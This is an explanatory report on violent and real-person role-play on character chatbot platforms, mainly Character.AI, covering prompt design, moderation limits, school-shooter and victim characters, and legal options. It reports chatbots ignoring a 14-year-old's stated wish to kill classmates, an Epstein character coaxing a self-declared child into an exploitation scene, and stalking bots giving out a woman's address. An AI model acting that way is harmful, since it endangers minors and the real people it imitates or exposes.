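# Violent role-play on character chatbot platforms and the protection of minors

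## How character chatbot platforms work and who uses them

A character chatbot platform is an online service where users write and publish personas for a chatbot and talk to those published by others. A language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, generates every persona's replies. Many of these characters come from cartoons, games and pop music, but some users have written characters that imitate real mass killers, their victims or other identifiable people, and minors could talk to these characters. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, concluded in a risk assessment that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI, the best known of the platforms, because of documented cases in which its chatbots encouraged self-harm and held sexual conversations with minors. Violence is harder to prohibit than either, because so much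 ordinary fiction contains it. An operator that blocked all violence would have little left to offer, so it has to distinguish acceptable scenes, such as a pirate battle, from harmful ones in private conversations, millions of times a day.

### From a creator's form to a conversation

To create a chatbot on Character.AI, a user fills in a form with a name, a picture and a greeting, which is the first message any visitor sees. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) describes the form's other fields. A short description serves as a subtitle in listings, and a long description of up to 500 letters lets the character introduce himself. In the character definition, the creator tells the model who the character is and how he speaks, for example that he is a retired ferry captain who believes every stranger owes him a fare. This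 field holds up to 32,000 letters, or several thousand words. Other platforms use similar forms. *The Basics*, a help page from the rival platform JanitorAI, lists an image and a name as required and the biography as optional.

Most creators write very little. Lee and Joseph crawled about three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025 and found that only 33% of the characters had a long description and 4% had a definition. The 4% figure may be too low, because a crawler records only what a page displays. Most characters do not display their full definition, according to Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*. Still, a great many characters seem to consist of little more than a name and a greeting, and the model fills the gap from its training. The result for Tam is a stock old sailor, while a character with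 a famous person's name draws on whatever the model learned about that person, even if the creator wrote none of it.

JanitorAI does not include the biography on a character's page in the chatbot's input. Someone who judges a character by its public page may therefore be reading text that has no effect on the chat, while missing the text that shapes the chatbot's replies.

Once Tam is finished, his creator can keep him private or make him public. A public character appears in the platform's lists and search results with a description, tags and a count of the chats people have had with it. Wei and colleagues found that users can commonly narrow these lists by the character's gender and by whether it produces adult content, neither of which concerns violence.

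When another user finds Tam and types a line, the model has no standing memory of the character. For every reply, the platform's software assembles one block of text, the prompt, and the model continues it. Character.AI's engineers published an account of how they build prompts, which a Chinese translator reproduced as *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*. One of its sample templates, for a simple question-answering bot, begins with the operator's instructions (the bot is "meant to be helpful and never harmful to humans"), followed by the user's message and then the character's name and a colon, for the model to complete. In role-play, where the model and often the user speak as people in an invented scene, the prompt also includes the persona the creator wrote and the chat so far. The model therefore receives the operator's rules and the creator's wishes in the same prompt, and where they conflict, the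 outcome depends on how the operator trained the model.

The prompt has a maximum length, so when a chat grows too long, some text must be left out. Character.AI's template system can drop the oldest messages first. *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who supply models to the character app Chai, gives a default limit of 512 tokens (fragments of words), or a few hundred words. The persona stays in the prompt throughout, while the creator's sample dialogue drops out as the conversation grows. Most platforms now allow much longer prompts, and many sell subscribers a higher limit, but the order in which text is dropped matters at any length. Late in a long chat, the prompt still describes Tam as a ferry captain, but it may no longer include the user's remark, hours earlier, that she is twelve. Unless the operator has stored that remark elsewhere, the system will not act on it.

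Filters can check both the user's messages and the character's replies. Character.AI can block a message before it reaches the character, and the user then sees a notice that the message "may not meet our community guidelines and wasn't sent", as archived by ConductAtlas, which collects companies' policies. Classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as allowed or violent) check the replies. Suppose the character Tam says, as a joke, that fare-dodgers go over the side. A strict classifier blocks the line, which is a false positive and irritates a user who is enjoying the joke. A lenient one allows it, but also allows some harmful lines, which are false negatives. No setting removes both kinds of error, and a single reply often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether to block it.

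### Character platforms, companions and assistants

Character.AI, Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and JanitorAI are character platforms, as is Meta's AI Studio, which lets people build characters and share them on Meta's apps. Their public catalogues of user-made characters set them apart from other chatbots. Wei and colleagues call such a catalogue the key feature of these services, and they left Replika out of their comparison of 16 platforms because it lacks one. Replika is a companion chatbot. It offers each user a single private persona, designed mostly by the company, for a relationship that may last for years. Nomi is a similar service. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are a third kind of chatbot, built to answer questions and do tasks. By default, each speaks in one voice that its maker has chosen and can test before release.

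The categories of chatbot overlap. Anyone can ask an assistant to play a ferry captain, and OpenAI lets users build custom versions of ChatGPT for others. Organizations concerned with children's safety also group chatbots differently. *Are Chatbots Safe for Kids?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media puts Character.AI, Replika and Nomi together as "social AI companions". When the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into chatbots that communicate like a friend or confidant, it sent orders to the owners of ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI, Snapchat, Instagram, WhatsApp and Grok. A figure for teenagers' use of "companions" can therefore cover quite different products depending on who collected it.

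Users write the chatbots' personalities on a character platform, and for violent role-play this is the difference that matters between these platforms and assistants or companions. The maker of an assistant or a companion is responsible for only one personality or a handful.

### A moderation problem on top of a model problem

Lee and Joseph argue that Character.AI is a social media site as well as a chatbot site. Users have profiles, follow one another and publish what they make. Unusually, they hardly ever talk to each other directly. Instead, one user writes a character and another chats with the model playing it.

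This arrangement gives the operator two jobs. It must control how its model behaves, as OpenAI and Google must, and police what users upload, as YouTube must. The second job would remain even if the model behaved perfectly, because a character with a murdered child's name and photograph can hurt the family before anyone chats with it. The jobs also interfere with each other. A moderator can read a post and know what it contains, but can't tell from a character's page exactly what the character will say, because that also depends on the model and the user. An innocuous page can therefore lead to a disturbing conversation, and a menacing page to a harmless one.

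The number of characters also makes them hard to review. According to a version of Character.AI's community guidelines archived by ConductAtlas, users have created hundreds of millions of characters. Spending ten seconds on each of the first hundred million would take one reviewer about 32 years of continuous work. A small team could review the most popular characters, since 1.6% of the characters in Lee and Joseph's sample (roughly 48,000) drew over 80% of all interactions. But characters that break the rules can go unnoticed among the obscure ones, which the sample probably underrepresents because the crawl started with creators on the site's front page and followed links between followers. Even so, the median character in the sample had 373 chats.

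Characters with the name, picture or life story of an identifiable person are common on the site. Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion interactions with characters that emulate real people, about a tenth of all interactions with characters from some fandom. Nearly all of these were with K-pop singers, athletes and internet celebrities. Their method started from names that appeared in more than 25 greetings, so it could detect a pop star but would miss a private person whom a single user had turned into a character. The count also provides very little evidence of how often the imitation is malicious.

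### Character.AI and its users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google. Shazeer was a main author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and the founding team included researchers who had built Google's early conversational systems, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a software vendor's collection of engineering case studies. The site opened to the public in the autumn of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Traffic grew from about 300 generated messages a second to more than 30,000 in roughly 18 months. Dupré (2026) notes in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the founders believed users should work out for themselves what the service was for, which helps to explain why the product was so open-ended from the start. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence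 to the company's technology. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* records that Character.AI shifted in 2025 towards building on open-source models instead of its own.

Character.AI's minimum age was 13 for years, and eSafety's *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, still lists that age. Hwb's *Character.AI*, the Welsh government's guide for families, gives 16. In November 2025, the company ended open-ended chat (free conversation with a character, as opposed to stories with limited choices) for under-18s. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the company has chosen a buyer for the platform. The sale excludes the accounts of under-18s and awaits court approval.

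It is uncertain how many people use Character.AI. Lee and Joseph cite more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, with the average user spending over an hour a day on the platform. In a complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) repeated the 20 million figure and added that over 180 million people visit the website each month. The larger figure probably counts visits rather than people, since it is nine times the number of monthly users. By April 2026 the company said only that it had "millions" of monthly users. Minors removed from Character.AI might move to its competitors, among which Wei and colleagues list JanitorAI with about 103 million monthly visits, PolyBuzz with 19 million and Talkie with 5 million.

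The firmest count of minors comes from the bankruptcy. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) summarises the objections of more than 40 attorneys general to the sale of users' data. By their account, the data covers over 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million, or about one in ten, belong to people registered as minors. This count could overstate or understate how many children used the service. Some accounts are surely dormant or duplicates, but the site long relied on the birth date that users typed in, without verifying it, so an unknown number of minors count as adults. One in ten is better treated as a minimum for the young share of the audience than as an estimate of it, since web traffic estimates that Lee and Joseph cite put more than half of the users at 24 or younger.

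In a 2025 health advisory quoted by Prothero, the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a bot says, and may struggle to distinguish simulated empathy from human understanding.

### Where an operator can intervene

An operator can restrict violent content at five points: when a user creates a character, when other users search for characters, when a message passes to or from the model, when the platform limits what a user can access based on age, and when someone makes a threat.

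A platform can refuse a character's name, picture or definition at creation, before any visitor sees it. Acting at this point takes the least effort, but the platform also has the least information, because many creators supply only a name and a greeting. A blocklist of forbidden names or words would stop a character with a notorious killer's name but not an original character with the same temperament.

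Instead of removing a character, an operator can keep it out of search results, recommendations, or the catalogue shown to a particular group of users. Under Character.AI's guidelines, under-18s could reach only "a narrower set of Characters". How much this protected them depended on how the company chose the set.

Only checks on messages examine the conversation itself, so only they can detect when a user steers Captain Tam toward dark themes. They are also the most prone to the two kinds of error described above, and they run on every message.

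A user's age determines how strict all the other controls are. Character.AI gave under-18s a separate model with what it called in its guidelines "additional and more conservative classifiers". A platform that has a user's age wrong applies the wrong catalogue, model and filters. The other controls therefore depend on age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for it to checking a document.

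A user may say something in a chat that sounds like a real plan rather than part of the fiction. ConductAtlas's summary of the same guidelines lists permanent bans and reports to law enforcement among the company's possible responses, and notes that the guidelines set out no procedure or right of appeal for either. Character.AI also gave flagged users risk scores, which the attorneys general found among the data for sale. A score can draw attention to a conversation, but a member of staff still has to read it and decide whether to call the police.

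## Characters modelled on mass killers

Between October 2024 and March 2026, reporters from four news organizations found characters modelled on school shooters on Character.AI. After each of the first four reports, the company removed the characters the reporters had pointed out, but the next reporter to look found similar ones.

### What reporters found

Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators* reported that at the start of October 2024, Character.AI hosted at least 16 characters modelled on the gunman who killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and 20 modelled on the gunman who attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. Several placed the user in the school on the day of the attack. Character.AI removed the Sandy Hook simulations after the story appeared, and a spokesperson said the company moderated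 characters "both proactively and in response to user reports". Gazetteer SF found no character of the man who killed six people near the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2014, so the company may already have been blocking some names.

Two months later, the technology news site Futurism found characters modelled on both the Sandy Hook gunman and the Santa Barbara killer. Reporters for *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) used an account with a stated age of 14. They could open all the school-shooter characters they found, and the platform did not react even when they typed that they wanted to kill their classmates. One creator had published more than 20 characters, nearly all of them young murderers, and claimed on the profile to have made them "for educational and historical purposes". Five were versions of the Sandy Hook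 gunman, and the most popular of these had over 27,000 chats.

Character.AI's home page then began recommending more characters modelled on killers to the supposed 14-year-old. One, based on a Columbine gunman, had more than 157,400 chats, over 400 times the median in Lee and Joseph's sample. Its description named the massacre and listed the guns he carried.

In early 2025, Dupré's *Character.AI Says It's Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* reported that many such characters were still online more than a month after Futurism had alerted Character.AI. One of them re-created a 2023 massacre at a school in Belgrade and had drawn hundreds of thousands of chats. Character.AI had emailed the test account to promote it. The company deactivated the character soon after Dupré asked about it, but left its creator's profile online with other characters based on the gunman and his victims.

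That October, a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, found characters on Character.AI portraying school shooters, alt-right extremists and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Epstein character was the main subject of the Bureau's report, *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*. Character.AI removed the characters that the Bureau flagged.

In March 2026, CNN published an investigation with the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, into whether chatbots would help someone plan an attack. CNN also found several school-shooter characters on Character.AI, including one of the Uvalde gunman that used his mirror selfie. On the day the investigation came out, Futurism ran a quick keyword search and found characters of 11 more killers, including the Sandy Hook, Columbine and Santa Barbara killers from Futurism's first investigation. One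 account had 24 characters of real killers, all with names and pictures. Some of the characters Futurism found had thousands of interactions.

### What the characters ask of a user

Most characters named after a killer place the user in an affectionate relationship with him, as his sibling, online friend, babysitter or girlfriend. The crime is missing or in the background, and the page may contain no violent word apart from the name. One version of the Sandy Hook gunman plays a dance game in an arcade. A Columbine killer appears as a gentle boyfriend who likes to cuddle, and a version that Futurism found in 2026 is "full of love". *Character Flaws*, a study of five character platforms by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, concluded that most mass-shooter characters exist for erotic play, with the killings as backstory.

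A few of these characters ask users to confide in them. Futurism found one, modelled on a Columbine killer, that offered "empathetic support" with anger, depression and schizophrenia. Of the designs in the reports, this seems the worst for a troubled teenager, because it encourages people who are struggling to discuss their anger with a character based on a mass murderer.

In a re-enactment, the user role-plays a real massacre, usually as a pupil. The Belgrade character put the user in an eighth-grade class and listed among the classmates, by first name, the gunman and the girls he killed. Other re-enactments have vague titles such as "Texas School", and the victims' names appear only once the chat opens. The user has to treat murdered children as fellow players, which harms the children's families regardless of how the user feels about it.

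Other scenes are set in an invented school. One opens with the user and a frightened friend hiding as footsteps come down the corridor, then stops for the user to decide what to do. Some describe weapons and injuries. But a thriller for teenagers might contain the same situation, and American pupils rehearse something like it in lockdown drills, so users may come to these scenes out of fear rather than admiration. Futurism reported them together with the romances and re-enactments, but the case for banning the school scenes is much weaker, and a blocklist of names would not catch them.

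In the openings that Futurism quoted, the user is a possible victim, never the gunman. But the chat is open-ended, so users can take on a different role.

### A fandom older than chatbots

Graphika links many of the characters to the True Crime Community (TCC), a fandom devoted to serial killers and mass murderers whose members were meeting online well before language models became popular. One profile full of shooters and serial killers, tagged for sexual role-play, carried the description "TCC for everyone". Graphika argues that making chatbots gives members another way to pursue an interest they already share. CyberScoop, reporting on the study, made the same point about the other communities Graphika examined. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, places the characters in what he calls "dark fandom" and compares some of their users to the women who wrote heartfelt letters to the serial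 killer Ted Bundy, but suspects that many others are merely curious.

The fandom helps to explain why the characters were so easy to find and why they came back after being deleted. Fans who want to share a favourite killer with each other have good reason to use his full name and photograph. When a platform deletes a character, the people who wanted it can make another in minutes.

Gizmodo's *Character.ai Lets Users Role Play With Chatbots Based on School Shooters* reports that some proponents of AI defend these chatbots on the grounds that this kind of fan fiction already exists in corners of the internet. It does, but a chatbot character responds to what the user has just said and continues for as long as the user does, unlike a story, which has an end and is the same for every reader. Allen thinks this difference matters for a very small number of people. A chatbot tends to agree with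 its user, so someone with a violent fantasy may find it confirmed. He also thinks a chatbot is far more likely than a film to push someone towards violence, though he bases this on how chatbots work and has no figures to support it.

Allen sees no "straight line" from chatting to violence and cites research that violent video games do not make the average player more violent. Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shooters, told Futurism that a chatbot would not cause an attack. But he worried that encouragement, or even an indifferent reply, might feel like permission to a person already "on the path of violence". The lack of reaction to the threats Futurism typed is therefore at least as serious as the characters themselves.

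The closest thing to direct evidence is a remark by Matt Kriner, head of the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism. Allen reports him as saying that would-be attackers have already re-created the Columbine killers as chatbots and talked to them, but gives no names, dates or number of cases. Even if Kriner is right, the chatbots may have reflected an existing interest and added little to it, since people who plan school attacks have studied Columbine for decades.

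### Extremists, Epstein and other platforms

Graphika searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for terms connected with violent extremism and counted the matching characters that were active at the end of January 2025. All five platforms had characters based on real violent extremists. Some imitated the Parkland, El Paso and Charleston gunmen, and nearly a dozen portrayed Luigi Mangione, then accused of shooting the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. Graphika also found six characters of Adolf Hitler across the platforms and cartoon versions of the Third Reich.

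Unlike the school shooter characters, the Hitler characters are closer to propaganda than to romance. They imitate his way of talking and repeat his ideology, and the user's part is to listen and perhaps to agree. Graphika attributes characters that repeat ideology with no erotic purpose to individuals acting alone rather than to a fandom. Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation, Jonathan Hall, has warned that extremists might build a "terrorist chatbot" to recruit people. Allen accepts that risk but expects a different problem sooner, in which an ordinary chatbot flatters the grievances of a lone user whom nobody has recruited.

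Epstein killed nobody, but characters based on him show how persistent such material is. Character.AI removed some after an inquiry from Gazetteer SF in October 2024. In January 2025, Graphika found one on a platform it did not name, with a scenario that invited the user to his island. By October 2025, "Bestie Epstein" was easy to find on Character.AI and had logged more than 3,000 conversations, according to Fortune (2025). After TBIJ's reporter told the character that she was a child, it kept coaxing her to share her secrets. She recalls in *Children and chatbots* (2025) that the chat quickly became a scene on the island in which she had to play someone being exploited. Unlike the murderers in the romances, whose crimes are in the past, this character re-enacted Epstein's offence during the conversation, with a user who had said she was a child.

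There is little evidence about other platforms. Graphika's search is the only systematic one, and reporters concentrated on Character.AI, which was famous, popular with teenagers and already facing lawsuits. Gazetteer SF did notice that Talkie, a rival of Character.AI, hosted one of the other scenarios in its story, a simulation of music producer Sean Combs's parties. The small number of reports about other platforms is probably due more to journalists rarely looking there than to those platforms having few such characters.

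### The company's answers

Character.AI did not reply to Futurism in December 2024, but the next month it told Forbes that the creators had violated its terms of service and that it had removed the characters (*Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots*, 2025). It said that users made "hundreds of thousands" of characters a day, which its staff moderated with the help of blocklists that they regularly expanded. It also promised to limit what under-18s could access on subjects such as crime and violence. The company gave a similar answer about its terms, removals and blocklists in March 2025, when Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*, reported on characters modelled on the son.

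The terms prohibited "excessively violent" content and anything "promoting terrorism or violent extremism", but a chatbot character of a killer who cuddles in a chair less clearly breaks either rule. A moderator would have to decide that affection for a murderer promotes his murders, which is a reasonable view but not the plain meaning of the words. The terms also banned impersonation, yet Gazetteer SF pointed out that anyone could talk to characters of Donald Trump or Nicki Minaj on the site. A ban on characters of mass killers would have been far easier to apply. The company seemed to enforce such a rule only when a journalist sent it a list.

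Character.AI did remove the characters on Futurism's list, as it claimed. Futurism had flagged three of the five Sandy Hook characters on one profile, and the company deactivated those three but left the other two online, along with the creator's account and the rest of the collection. It has gone further elsewhere: Gazetteer SF cites a report that it suspended the person who had made a character of a murdered teenager. The number of new characters may well explain why nobody at the company had noticed this profile before, but not why it deleted three characters and left up two others of the same man.

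*Character.ai Chatbots Allegedly Emulating School Shooters and Their Victims*, entry 899 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 17 December 2024 and classifies it as "exposure to toxic content". It states that Character.AI responded by removing the offending chatbots. The entry is based on two articles, from Futurism and Forbes, and includes none of the later findings, so a researcher who relied on it would think the matter had ended in January 2025.

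Fifteen months after Futurism's first investigation, characters modelled on the killers it had named were still on the site. Some of the pages may have been old ones that nobody had deleted, but one character in Futurism's 2026 search must have been newer. It imitated the man who attacked an adult education centre in Sweden in February 2025, after the company's statement to Forbes, so somebody created it while the company was, by its own account, adding names to its blocklists. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) describes the company's approach as "deeply reactive", and the sequence of reports and removals supports that description.

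Character.AI also said that every chat carries prominent disclaimers, which tell users that a character is not a real person and that they should treat everything it says as fiction (Education Week, September 2025). This is a sensible reply to the fear that a child will mistake software for a human being, but it has little bearing on characters modelled on killers. A fan who flirts with a chatbot of a Columbine gunman knows that he died in 1999, and the fantasy is the attraction. Nor does a disclaimer help the families in Belgrade, because their daughters' names were real.

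### How common the characters were and who used them

Graphika found that no platform had more than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters, a category that includes racist caricatures as well as killers. It compared this with an estimated "tens or hundreds of thousands" of characters per platform. That estimate is far too low for Character.AI, where Lee and Joseph crawled about three million characters, of which 50 would be one in 60,000.

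The true share is probably higher, because Graphika searched only a sample of keywords and would have missed characters with unexpected labels. A few months earlier, before the company's removals, Gazetteer SF had counted 36 Character.AI characters based on just two gunmen, and the single account that Futurism found in 2026 held 24. Even if Graphika missed nine out of ten, though, such characters would be a tiny part of the catalogue. The reports show that anyone who looked could easily find them. They also show that in December 2024 the home page could show them to a 14-year-old who had already opened a few, but not that an ordinary teenager was likely to come across one.

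The chat counts are also hard to interpret. Futurism took the 244,500 chats shown on one creator's profile to be the creator's own, while Gizmodo, summarising the story, attributed more than 200,000 chats to the creator's characters. If Futurism is right, one person can have more chats than the Columbine character on the home page had received from all its users, and a high count might come from a few heavy users. Even on Gizmodo's reading, the number of users is still unknown.

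It is unknown how many of those people were minors. Futurism proved in 2024 that an account registered to a 14-year-old could open the characters, and Dupré's email shows that the company promoted one to such an account. Neither finding shows how many real 14-year-olds opened them. About one in ten US accounts in the bankruptcy data belongs to a registered minor, but nobody knows whether minors were more or less drawn to these characters than adults. The March 2026 findings offer even less evidence about minors, because by then Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and Futurism reported no attempt to reach the characters from a minor's account.

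What users took from the conversations is the least documented part of the subject. Futurism quoted the characters' pages and a psychologist, but nobody who had talked to the characters for their own reasons. A character's conversation count could include a girl writing a tragic romance with a killer, a boy wondering what he would do if a gunman came to his school, and a boy planning a school shooting. Distinguishing between them would require reading the chats, and Character.AI never published a study of those.

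## Characters modelled on victims and other real people

In 2024, Futurism found Character.AI characters modelled on school shooters and on the children they had killed. It withheld the victims' names but said that they had died at Sandy Hook, Columbine, Robb Elementary in Uvalde and a school in Belgrade. The youngest was six, and the character based on that child had nearly 16,000 chats. Some creators wrote the children as ghosts or angels who tell the user where they died and how old they were. Others cast the user as the child's friend, teacher, parent or love interest. Many of the character pages included the child's full name, a photograph and details of the child's life.

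### From a news report to a character

A creator needs very little information to model a character on a real person. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI's creation form requires only a name and a greeting, and makes the character public by default. For a murder victim, a quick search turns up her name and photograph, news reports supply her age, her school and the way she died, and the model makes up the rest.

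A creator can publish a character modelled on a real person without anyone's permission. The form doesn't require proof that the person agreed, and the family isn't notified when the page goes up. Character.AI's terms prohibited impersonation, but a creator could accept the terms and then break them. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that a basic keyword filter blocked slurs, profanity and similar text, though not reliably. They reported a character described as a paedophile, and it was still online several months later. A filter for offensive words would not normally block a dead girl's name. The company also kept blocklists to prevent impersonation, but these covered only the names that someone had thought to add.

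### Jennifer Ann Crecente

An ex-boyfriend murdered Jennifer Ann Crecente in 2006, during her last year of high school in Austin, Texas. Her father, Drew, founded a charity in her name to warn teenagers about dating violence and set up a Google alert for new mentions of her or the charity. Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024) reports that he woke one Wednesday to an alert that led him to a Character.AI chatbot with his daughter's name and yearbook photograph.

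The page described her as an expert in journalism who could talk about video games, probably a mix-up with her uncle Brian, who founded the gaming news site Kotaku. The description contained no violence, and the character had been used in only about 69 chats. Her name and face were enough to hurt her father, who spoke of having to confront "this terrible trauma" again.

Crecente used the company's support form to ask it to delete the character, keep its data on whoever had made it, and stop anyone from making another. He received an automated reply with a case number. That same morning, his brother posted an angry message to almost 31,000 followers on X. Character.AI replied to the post an hour and a half later, saying it had removed the character for breaking its impersonation rules. Crecente himself had heard nothing more. He worried about other families, who "might not have a brother who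 has a background as a journalist".

Nobody has established how long the character had been online. Google's alert shows only when its search engine found the page, which could be long after someone created it. Futurism later dated the episode to August 2024, but NDTV gives 2 October for both the discovery and the removal, which matches the date on the uncle's post. Futurism also mentioned an apology from the company, but Crecente complained to Business Insider that he had received none.

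### Molly Russell, Brianna Ghey and Sewell Setzer

Later the same month, the Telegraph found Character.AI characters modelled on two British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online, and two teenagers murdered Brianna, 16, in 2023. The company said it deleted the characters after being alerted to them, according to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*. It is not public how long the characters had been up or how quickly they were deleted. The foundation set up in Molly's memory called the episode an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation". Ofcom, the British regulator, responded by explaining how online safety law applies to chatbots.

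The investigation also found a character modelled on Brianna's mother, Esther, who is alive. *'A gut punch': Character.AI criticised over 'horrific' Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell* (Carroll, 2024) quotes the children's charity NSPCC accusing the company of pursuing "growth and profit at the expense of safety and decency".

Character.AI told the BBC, as it usually did, that it moderated characters proactively. But its moderators had not found these characters or the one modelled on Jennifer Crecente. A Google alert led to the discovery of hers, and a newspaper found the others.

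Character.AI's failure in March 2025 is harder to excuse, because the company was hosting imitations of a boy whose mother, Megan Garcia, was suing it over his death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with the platform's chatbots. Dupré, in *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations*, reports that the platform hosted at least four public characters based on him, each made by a different creator. Accounts registered to minors could open all four. Some mocked him, and one, which its creator called a tribute, asked whether the user could "free him from C.AI". Garcia's lawyers said that users could hold voice calls with an imitation of his voice.

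Garcia found the first of these characters herself, and Fortune (2025) reports that her lawyers found several more with a simple search of the app. By then the lawsuit was five months old, and Character.AI had at least as much reason to put Setzer's name on its blocklist as any other private person's. Some of the creators had used variations on his name, which a list of exact names may have missed, but a weekly staff search for it would probably have found the characters.

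### Celebrities

Most characters modelled on real people depict celebrities who are still alive. Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion interactions with such characters. About two-thirds were with K-pop singers, and most of the rest were with other celebrities, many of them YouTubers. A typical scene is a romance in which the star has power over the user. Kieserman and colleagues quote one, with 25 million interactions, in which Jungkook, a singer in the band BTS, is a chief executive and the user is his assistant.

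Character.AI's policy barred impersonating public figures without their consent. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* reports that the company removed user-made characters of the actor Timothée Chalamet, the singer Chappell Roan and the American football player Patrick Mahomes after campaign groups tested them with child accounts. Enforcing the policy strictly would have removed a large and popular part of the company's catalogue. Kieserman and colleagues noticed that the company's curated public index of characters left out popular imitations of people such as Elon Musk, although these characters were available on the site. They don't explain the gap, but the company may have been happy to host these characters and reluctant to advertise them.

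### Private individuals

A character modelled on a classmate, a teacher or a former partner could be more dangerous than one modelled on a pop star, because the user may be able to find the real person. The one well-documented case involved stalking rather than violent role-play.

James Florence, a Massachusetts man, harassed more than a dozen women he knew over 16 years. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted using one woman's name, picture and personal information to create at least three chatbots on two platforms between September 2023 and July 2024. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?" The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) identifies the woman as a university professor and names CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI among the platforms he used. *Invisible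 No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women, describes male strangers pulling into her driveway and parking outside her house.

The chatbots were a small part of what Florence did, which included hacking accounts and posting faked nude images. He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse images, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in July 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). The chatbots caused harm because they were public and strangers could talk to them, as Florence needed. A platform that refused home addresses, or acted on a complaint from the woman, could have prevented much of that harm.

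Rehearsal is different because the user needs no audience. A pupil could make a private character of a boy in his class and act out an attack on him without the boy knowing. No news story or court case seems to describe this. Schools mostly report other kinds of abuse, such as sexual deepfakes of pupils, and Education Week (2026) describes schools drawing up plans to respond to these. Deepfakes come to light because pupils share them, but a private character is visible only to its creator and the platform, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such role-play doesn't happen.

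McGlynn and colleagues argue that role-played abuse can desensitise users and serve as practice for real abuse, but they have little research to draw on. Their review of more than 2,300 studies found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women, and half of those were about Replika. Practice can also be harmless or even useful. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Reddit user who acts out situations that set off mental health crises in the past, and who says this helps with recovery. A bullied girl might similarly rehearse standing up to a character modelled on her bully, though the character's page might look exactly like one made by a stalker.

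### What a ban would cost

The simplest rule would forbid characters based on real people without permission. Victims' families have a strong case for it. Sue Morris, who directs bereavement services at a Boston cancer hospital, told Business Insider that unexpectedly seeing a dead relative's likeness hits hard even after many years. Living people also have reason to object to invented words being attributed to them, and someone with a stalker has a more urgent reason to want her address kept out of a chatbot.

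But a strict rule requiring consent would also end satire of politicians, who are unlikely to agree to it, and characters based on historical figures, who can't. Fans wrote stories about real singers long before chatbots existed, and most of them did no obvious harm. Some bereaved people make chatbots of their dead relatives for comfort, so mourners don't all share one view of the practice.

Micah Miner, who directs instructional technology for a school district near Chicago, told Education Week in 2023 that a James Madison chatbot written by a left-leaning Democrat could explain the Constitution differently from one written by a conservative Republican. He would encourage teachers to use such characters only in lessons about how AI works. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, told Business Insider that the Crecente chatbot was "not quite impersonation", since it was plainly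 a machine, but that it wasn't parody either.

A narrower rule would require permission only for characters based on private people, or from their families if they are dead. That would protect Crecente, Setzer and the murdered schoolchildren while barely restricting satire or biography, because people known only for how they died have no public conduct to mock or explain. The rule would be harder to apply to someone like Anne Frank, a murdered child whom a history teacher might have good reasons to want as a character. Most of the characters in the reports are much clearer cases.

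### What the law gives to whom

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. In the United States it is mostly a matter of state law, and in many places it ends at death. Some states, including California, extend it to heirs, but these laws were designed chiefly for the estates of famous people, whose likenesses have commercial value, and are poorly suited to the family of a murdered schoolgirl. Thalen, in *AI company allowed user to generate interactive character based on murdered teen*, quotes Crecente's letter to Character.AI, which objected to "commercial use" of the character and said that it "intentionally inflicts emotional distress". Both phrases suggest possible legal claims, but intentional infliction of emotional distress would be hard to prove against someone who had written a bland page about video games.

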